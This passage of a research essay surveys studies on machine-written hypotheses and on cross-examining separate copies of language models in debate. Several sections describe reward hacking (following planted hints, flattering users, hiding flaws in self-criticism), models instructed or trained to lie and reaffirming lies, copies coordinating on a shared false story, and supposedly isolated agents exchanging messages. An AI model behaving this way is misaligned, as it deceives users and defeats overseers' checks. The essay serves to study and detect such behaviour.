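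3. Have the language model answer each candidate question for every photograph.
4. Compare how well the old and new lists predict the remaining labels, and accept or reject the replacement.

They went through the whole list five times and averaged the predictions of the lists they found along the way. This gave a distribution over hypotheses, as Barnes had wanted, rather than a single best guess.

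The fourth step follows Bayes's rule, although nobody has to state the prior as a number. Let c be the current list and c′ the proposed one. In the simplest version, the language model sees no data and proposes questions in proportion to how plausible it finds them. The prior is then already built into the proposals, and the search accepts c′ with probability

min(1, P(labels | c′) / P(labels | c)).

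A list that predicts better always replaces the old one, and a list that scores two nats worse replaces it about 14 per cent of the time. Feng and colleagues rejected this version because its proposals come from a model that has seen no data, which produces too many irrelevant questions. If the model saw all the data first, no evidence would remain to check its proposals, and the search would have to accept every one. Showing the model part of the data and checking its proposals against the rest avoids both problems.

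This partly answers Ngo's objection that he had no idea how to assign a prior to a hypothesis with many claims. People could also express a prior through the guides they propose, without rating each one. In this experiment, though, the prior came from the language model. People judged the questions only in a separate study on predicting which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. After the search had finished, four clinicians rated the questions for relevance from 1 to 3. The system's questions averaged 2.5, and those from other methods averaged at most 2.1.

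Feng and colleagues also proved that, as the data grow, the search settles on the lists that predict best, even if the language model's prior is poor. The proof assumes IID data. In the husky example, the same property could let the data outweigh a good prior, so that the search favours lists that rely on snow.

### Words compared with weights

The bird experiment included a comparison with a neural network trained on the same photographs.

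| Method | Accuracy | Uncertainty about unfamiliar species (entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions found by the Bayesian search | 0.680 | 0.865 |
| ResNet50, an image network with its last layer retrained | 0.664 | 0.914 |
| Features that people chose and annotated | 0.658 | 0.758 |
| Questions written by a language model, without revision | 0.640 | 0.663 |
| Questions added one at a time to correct mistakes | 0.538 | 0.842 |

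The questions did about as well as the network, since the lead of 0.016 is well within the margin of error. The network was also a fairly weak comparison. The researchers retrained only its last layer, and it overfitted the small sets of photographs, learning chance details of the training pictures. With thousands of photographs of each species, a fully retrained network might do better than the questions by using patterns that nobody has put into words.

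In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph and colleagues (2026) tested text in a harder way, by comparing prompts with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model's weights so that it earns more reward. Each of their three settings had a deliberately flawed reward that a model could exploit, which is called *reward hacking*. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following it. The second rewarded the model for agreeing with the mistaken ideas of users who had trusted its advice before. In the third, the model built chains of linked words and then had to criticise its own work, and it could earn more reward by not mentioning the flaws.

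They used *GEPA*'s method to find prompts that earned a high reward when a language model followed them. In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much as reinforcement learning did. The gap narrowed when the model that revised the prompts could also see examples of the trained model's work. These results don't necessarily contradict *GEPA*'s subtitle, which says that its method "can outperform reinforcement learning", because the paper's evidence is largely that the method learns more from fewer attempts. Optimising prompts may work better when examples are scarce, but reinforcement learning may overtake it once the model has trained long enough to learn what the prompts leave out.

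The prompts made the hacking easier to see. Most prompts that produced frequent hacking described it openly, while models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When a language model deleted the exploitative instructions, hacking fell and performance on the intended task improved.

That search selected instructions only for reward, without regard to how plausible humans would find them. Deleting the bad instructions afterwards, like crossing out the sentence about snow in a finished guide, removes them without replacing them. Including the human prior in the score would push the search towards better replacements. Editing also works only if the editor recognises the problem. In a few cases, the language model deleted the main description of the hack but left phrases that still indirectly caused some hacking.

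A prompt also doesn't need to mention anything that the model following it already does. In an early version of the word-chain setting, the model often left out the self-criticism before the search began, so the prompt didn't need to tell it to. The researchers had to reword the task to get a model that started out criticising itself. Similarly, a labeller who already believes that huskies are the dogs on snow would use that rule even if z never mentioned it. People reading z would find nothing wrong with it, because the rule would come from the labeller rather than the text.

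### When people apply the text

In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave people machine-written hypotheses. On five datasets, a language model wrote hypotheses from published research and labelled examples, and separate runs of language models applied them. Their group, Chicago HAI, reports that accuracy was 11.92 per cent higher with GPT and 6.03 per cent higher with Llama than when the models saw only a few labelled examples.

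Using labelled data as well as the literature improved accuracy by 16.54 per cent with GPT and 14.97 per cent with Llama, compared with using hypotheses from the literature alone. *HypoEval* (2025) uses written hypotheses to help a language model grade summaries and stories. Its performance fell by an average of 7.25 per cent when a model wrote the hypotheses without seeing any data. The hypotheses in these systems therefore contain information from D that the language model did not supply unprompted, as z is supposed to.

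People then used the hypotheses on two of the tasks. Their accuracy at recognising AI-written text rose from 58.86 to 73.05 per cent. If the hypotheses had made no difference, a gain this large would have had about a 1 per cent chance of occurring. Accuracy on the deception task rose by 7.44 percentage points.

To compare the first result with the husky example, suppose that people's stated confidence matched their accuracy both with and without the hypotheses. The hypotheses would then gain about 0.095 nats on each text, so about 160 texts would make up for a disadvantage of 15 nats in the prior. Machine-written hypotheses can therefore give people a useful amount of help with prediction. But the study measured this help only after the search. While the system was choosing hypotheses, language models applied them.

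A text may help a model for reasons that would not help a person. Feng and colleagues' example is the question "does this bird have a gray breast". A person looking at a blue-breasted bird would answer no, or 0, but a system that can answer in fractions might give 0.2. The fraction carries extra information about the bird, so the search would rate the question as more useful than it would be to a person. To limit this effect, they did not train the question-answering model jointly with the formula that predicted the species. They also did not train it to imitate a person's answers, which Christiano's scheme would require.

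Hypotheses written in a formal language avoid part of this difficulty. The survey *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025) points out that a program can apply a formal rule and always derive the correct consequence. The predictions of a rule in ordinary language depend on how the reader understands it.

### A phrase that depends on the majority

Sengupta, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, found a real case like the husky on snow. The task was to predict a speaker's party from speeches in the US Congress. Earlier methods had produced the rule that speakers who say "I ask unanimous consent" are Republicans, but the phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority. The rule was accurate on the data as a whole because one party held the majority in most of the speeches, but it predicted the wrong party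 in some sessions.

Their own system, ExperiGen, uses two language models. One proposes a hypothesis, and the other designs statistical tests that control for alternative explanations, such as which party is in the majority. The first model revises the hypothesis until it passes or the system rejects it. On ten tasks, the resulting hypotheses predicted 7 to 17 percentage points better on average than those from earlier methods. Sengupta and colleagues report a lead of 7 to 14 points on data unlike the training data. Data scientists who reviewed the findings judged fewer than 5 per cent to be false, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the earlier methods. These comparisons are only with other systems that write hypotheses, so they do not show whether the hypotheses could predict as well as a network trained directly on the same labels.

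The statistical tests can distinguish a phrase used by Republicans from one used by the majority party only because the speeches come from sessions with different majorities. If D contained only sessions with a Republican majority, no test on D could distinguish "Republicans use this phrase" from "the majority party uses this phrase". Someone who knows how Congress works might still prefer the second rule, because the majority runs the business of the chamber. ExperiGen does prompt the language model for plausible hypotheses, but it relies on the model to judge plausibility, and it also prompts for hypotheses that differ from those already found.

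Other researchers have tried to make prompts more reliable on new data without using anyone's prior. Li (2025), in *DRO-InstructZero*, reports that popular search methods often do worse when the data change, because they maximise the average score on a single data source. Li's search instead maximises the worst expected score over all distributions within a fixed distance of the original, and it gained about 25 points on a debugging task with shifted data. Whether this would help with huskies depends on how one measures distance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from D, for example, is infinite for any distribution that includes pictures to which D gives no probability, so a search that used it could give more weight to unusual snowy photographs but none to a husky on grass.

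The bird experiment tested a different kind of shift. Feng and colleagues showed each system a species it had not been trained to recognise, so none of the available answers was correct. They measured how widely the system spread its probabilities, since it should be unsure. The questions from the Bayesian search did better than other lists but not as well as the image network. A warning that the system is unsure is useful, but a labeller who sees a familiar breed in a new setting also needs the correct answer.

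One of their examples shows how words might help with that too. Given a photograph of a dog in rainbow-coloured wings, the language model gave a probability of one half that it showed "vibrant feathers", with the explanation that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers. A person who reads that explanation can see why the question doesn't work well for this photograph and correct the prediction.

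Chicago HAI also reports that its combined method was the most accurate on held-out datasets unlike the training data, for every model and task it tried. This supports the idea that written rules can carry over to new data. But this result and ExperiGen's results don't come from tests like the husky example, so they can't show how often a sensible prior would keep the search from settling on a misleading feature.

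### The missing human prior

A commenter on the post by Biddulph and colleagues noticed "big similarities" between their method and imitative generalisation, which the commenter called theoretically promising but underspecified. The commenter knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation, and no one appears to have published a run of the whole scheme yet.

The experiments make two parts of the 2020 proposal, both open questions at the time, more credible. Language models can search over short texts well enough to improve predictions, and people can use such texts to make better predictions themselves. It is also encouraging that a few worded questions performed about as well as an image network on small datasets, though the reinforcement learning results suggest that text will often perform worse.

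None of these studies tested the human prior, because people judged the texts only after the search had chosen them, if at all. Some of those judgements were also about novelty. Sengupta and colleagues asked senior academics to review 25 hypotheses about persuasion, and they rated 88 per cent as moderately or strongly novel. Novelty is useful to a scientist looking for discoveries, but a hypothesis has a high human prior when it fits what people already expect. Nobody in these studies trained a model to imitate people's judgements of plausibility, or used people's answers to a sample of D′ to train a final model.

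The missing experiment looks feasible with existing tools if the guide is only a page or two long. Researchers could collect D and D′ as in the husky example and run the same search with and without people's judgements of plausibility. People would then apply the winning guides to D′, and researchers would compare their answers with those of a network trained on D. If people's priors help, the guides found using their judgements should do better on the grass images, even when they do no better on the snow images. The experiment would not test a library-length guide that nobody can read, or the models that people would need to use it.

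## Language models questioned in separate copies

No one appears to have published an experiment in which debating models question saved copies of each other. Barnes and colleagues tested their rules only on people. Other researchers have since tried parts of the procedure on language models, mostly to catch factual errors. Some use one model to question another about a claim. Others return a model to an earlier point in a conversation, or run it several times and compare the answers.

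### One model examines another

In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) borrowed the idea of cross-examination from the courtroom, where a lawyer tries to draw a witness into a contradiction. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. A second, the examiner, writes questions about it, reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner then declares the claim correct or incorrect, and if its verdict is unclear, the claim counts as rejected. For instance, an examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answered Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

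The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of four collections. In one version, GPT-3 played both roles under different instructions, and the majority verdict of three examinations decided each claim. The simplest baseline was to ask the model once whether it was sure.

| Question set | Wrong claims rejected by cross-examination | Correct claims rejected by cross-examination | Wrong claims rejected by "are you sure?" | Correct claims rejected by "are you sure?" |
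|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 78% | 5% | 18% | 2% |
| TriviaQA | 72% | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Natural Questions | 77% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| PopQA | 71% | 20% | 23% | 10% |

Cross-examination caught three to four times as many wrong claims, but it also raised more false alarms. Another baseline, which rejected claims that GPT-3 had assigned a low probability, caught 84 per cent of the wrong claims on TriviaQA but also rejected 45 per cent of the correct ones. Without follow-up questions, the share of wrong claims that the examiner caught fell by 6 to 7 percentage points.

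A false-alarm rate of 20 per cent is a serious problem if the examinee is usually right. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 100 are wrong. An examiner that rejects 75 per cent of the wrong claims and 20 per cent of the correct ones will reject 75 wrong claims and 180 correct ones. An examinee newer than GPT-3 might contradict itself less often when it is right.

Some false claims survived because the examinee's answers supported one another. ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. Under questioning, it added that the solid has eight triangular faces and 12 edges, and that three edges meet at each vertex. These numbers fit together, because eight triangles have 24 corners, and three corners at each vertex make eight vertices. The examiner accepted the claim. To find the contradiction, it would have needed relevant mathematics such as Euler's formula, by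 which the vertices minus the edges plus the faces of such a solid come to 2, whereas ChatGPT's numbers come to 4.

### Returning to the moment of the claim

Each of Cohen's examinees could read the earlier questions and answers, and could use them to keep its answers consistent. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked a question straight after a suspected lie, recorded the answer, then reset the conversation to the lie before asking the next question. The model therefore answered each of the 48 questions without seeing the others.

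Most of the lies the researchers studied came from models that they had instructed or trained to lie, on questions that the models otherwise answered correctly. When they asked GPT-3.5 about a lie it had just told, it reaffirmed the lie in more than 80 per cent of cases, without being told to. A snapshot is unlikely to confess because its context still contains the lie and any instructions that led to it. But cross-examination doesn't need a confession, because if every copy repeats the same claim with the same meaning, the opponent has a fixed claim to challenge.

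Their lie detector asked the model a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, including nonsense about whether "swift idea quakes" are green. A statistical formula then estimated from the pattern of answers whether the model had just lied, without looking for contradictions. They trained it on GPT-3.5 and found that it also worked on other models and on lies told in a simulated sales job, though they did not fully understand why. A judge in a debate would have to take such a detector on trust, whereas she can read two contradictory answers for herself.

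*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, describes another version of cross-examination, in which a debater erases its opponent's memory of the debate and asks it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. Without the debate in its context, a copy has less reason to defend an earlier lie, but it can't explain what "the iceberg" referred to in a sentence it has never seen. A fresh copy is therefore better for checking a fact, while a snapshot is better for settling what a statement meant.

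### Lies, ignorance and chance

A contradiction can mean that a model lied, that it does not know the answer, or that its answers vary from run to run. Using both fresh copies and snapshots can help to separate these. Suppose a model claims in a debate that an octahedron has eight vertices. Developers put the question to ten fresh copies and to ten snapshots saved just after the claim. The results might look like this:

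| Explanation | Fresh copies | Snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| The model lied | All say six | Nearly all say eight |
| The model has a mistaken belief | All say eight | All say eight |
| The model was guessing | Some say six, some eight, some twelve | Many repeat eight, others change |
| The model made a random slip | Nearly all say six | Some repeat eight, others correct it |

A mistaken belief may produce no contradiction. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the examinee usually had no reason to lie, so its contradictions mostly reflected ignorance or chance. The researchers also asked GPT-3 to write false claims. On three of the question sets, the examiner rejected 88 to 99 per cent of these claims, well above its rate for GPT-3's own mistakes. On LAMA, it rejected 76 per cent, slightly below its rate for GPT-3's own mistakes. These results suggest that contradictions are easier to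 find when the model can also produce the right answer.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) does more to rule out ignorance and chance. The researchers first ask a question five times under ordinary instructions and keep it only if the model answers correctly every time. If the model contradicts that answer while playing a role, they count the reply as a lie. A model that guesses right half the time would have only a 3 per cent chance of passing all five checks. One that is right 80 per cent of the time would have a 33 per cent chance, so the test can still let some unstable answers through.

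That method requires known answers, which are missing for the questions in D′. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) avoids this requirement by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, whether or not the belief is true. Its stricter test repeats the same prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if it lies even once. This catches occasional lies, but a model would also fail because of a single random slip. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for contradictions between a model's answers to a simple question and a related complicated one. The paper acknowledges that this cannot distinguish deception from guessing on the complicated question.

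Another approach is to ask the model about its confidence. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), three models that had followed an instruction to give false answers rated the probability that those answers were true at 0.05 to 0.12 on average. They rated how confidently they would defend the answers higher, at 0.21 to 0.52. A model with a mistaken belief should rate its answer as probably true. The comparison works only if the model reports its belief honestly, and a model that is hiding something might not.

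In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), researchers gave a model each moral dilemma five times in separate runs. Many answers that were deceptive in the first run became honest in the others, while honest answers seldom became deceptive. They saw the same difference when they added random noise to the model's activations.

The model's overall rate of honesty can explain part of such a difference. Suppose it answers each scenario at random and is honest 80 per cent of the time. Another run would then reverse 80 per cent of its deceptive answers and 20 per cent of its honest ones, even though it holds neither kind more firmly. The result is still useful for cross-examination, because if each copy repeats a lie only one time in five, the chance that ten copies all repeat it is about one in ten million.

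All these designs need some condition in which the model has no reason to lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when developers train a model to give a false answer after some trigger, the model may know the answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. If a model gives the same false answer in every setting, its lie will look the same in the table above as a mistaken belief.

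### Asking what a term means

The transcripts that Cohen and colleagues published include two ambiguous claims that the examiner judged inconsistently. ChatGPT was both examiner and examinee in each case. As examinee, it claimed that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing", then named two co-writers under questioning. The examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only one of three writers. In the other examination, the examinee claimed that the producer of the film *Precious* was Lee Daniels and then listed six producers, but the examiner accepted the claim. The examiner took "written by" to mean written by one person alone but did not apply the same standard to "the producer", and it never asked the examinee which meaning it intended.

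Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing meanings. They asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme (an approximate rhyme), and then asked the same model in a separate query whether the text was an example. They did this for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Each model received a score, where 0 meant no contradictions and 1 meant as many as random guessing would produce. Guessing produces a contradiction half the time, so the proportion of contradictions is half the score.

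| Model | Score | Contradictions per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | about 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Average of nine models | 0.22 | 11 |

The study did not involve lying and gives no false-alarm rate, but any contradiction that a judge took as a sign of dishonesty would have been a false alarm. An opponent who asked ten such questions would catch GPT-4o in at least one contradiction 98 per cent of the time, and o3-mini 14 per cent of the time, if the contradictions are independent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates may be too high for current ones. Still, the two models differ so much that developers would have to measure how often a particular model contradicts itself when it is honest before they let a judge draw conclusions from a contradiction.

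Mancoridis and colleagues also found that a correct definition is weak evidence of how a model will use a term. In a separate test, seven models defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 28 per cent of the examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not fit it. In a debate about the iceberg, it would therefore be safer to ask a snapshot whether the 200 millilitres of air count towards the displacement than to ask it to define "displacement".

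Sometimes the model has no fixed meaning for its copies to report. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a guessing game in which one model receives ten numbers, is meant to secretly select one, and answers another model's yes-or-no questions about it. If ten snapshots named different numbers, the model may never have settled on one, so the disagreement would not show that it had lied. Models could record their choice in private notes, as in the team version of cross-examination, for the snapshots to read.

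### Questions from a judge

In *consultancy*, a judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that, in three earlier studies, judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In the version with human consultants, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A consultant remembers the whole conversation and can adapt its answers, so these results show a weakness in ordinary questioning more than in questioning snapshots.

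The paper itself proposes accepting a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a known limit on how often false claims get through. If that limit is one in ten, a false claim gets through three checks at most one time in a thousand. The limit has to hold whatever the model has already said, because that can influence what the person asks next.

Plain debate has had mixed results with language models as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that, in one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent. The drop was not quite statistically significant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that debate does not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge unless the debaters have information that the judge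 lacks.

Neither result shows whether cross-examination would help. To find out, researchers could run the same debates with and without snapshots, on questions where a key term has two readings. They should include debates in which the honest side made an ambiguous statement, to measure how often the questioning makes honest debaters lose.

### Copies that agree without communicating

Questioning separate copies of a model is useful only if the copies cannot exchange information. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Developers therefore have to check that copies are separate.

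Even perfectly isolated copies share the same weights, so they all start with the same preference among answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) tries to distinguish agreement due to this preference from agreement due to any further dependence between runs. In either case, once the preference is clear, a tenth copy adds little evidence that the answer is right.

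Copies that lie also have to settle on the same lie. This resembles a game where two people each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. People often succeed by picking an answer that stands out, called a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) investigates whether models do this too, and *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests separate copies of one model on similar games. In one example from the second paper, two agents independently choose the same action and earn 3 and 2 points. The random strategies that game theory prescribes would earn them an average of 1.2 points each.

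A dishonest debater's snapshots could all settle on the same obvious false story in the same way, though the opponent could probably predict that story too. The danger is greatest when the judge takes the snapshots' agreement as a sign that the story is true.

Using a different model as a witness may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97 per cent of the time. Models were more likely to share errors if they were more accurate or came from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models judging other models' answers were about as correlated across companies as within them. Choosing a witness from another company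 may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them, so correct answers were often outvoted. In a debate, a model with the correct answer could at least argue for it.

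Agreement between models sometimes hides an ambiguity in the question. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all answered a chemistry problem with 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Asking more models to solve the problem might have produced more identical answers, but asking whether it called for the energy per mole or per gram would have revealed the mismatch.
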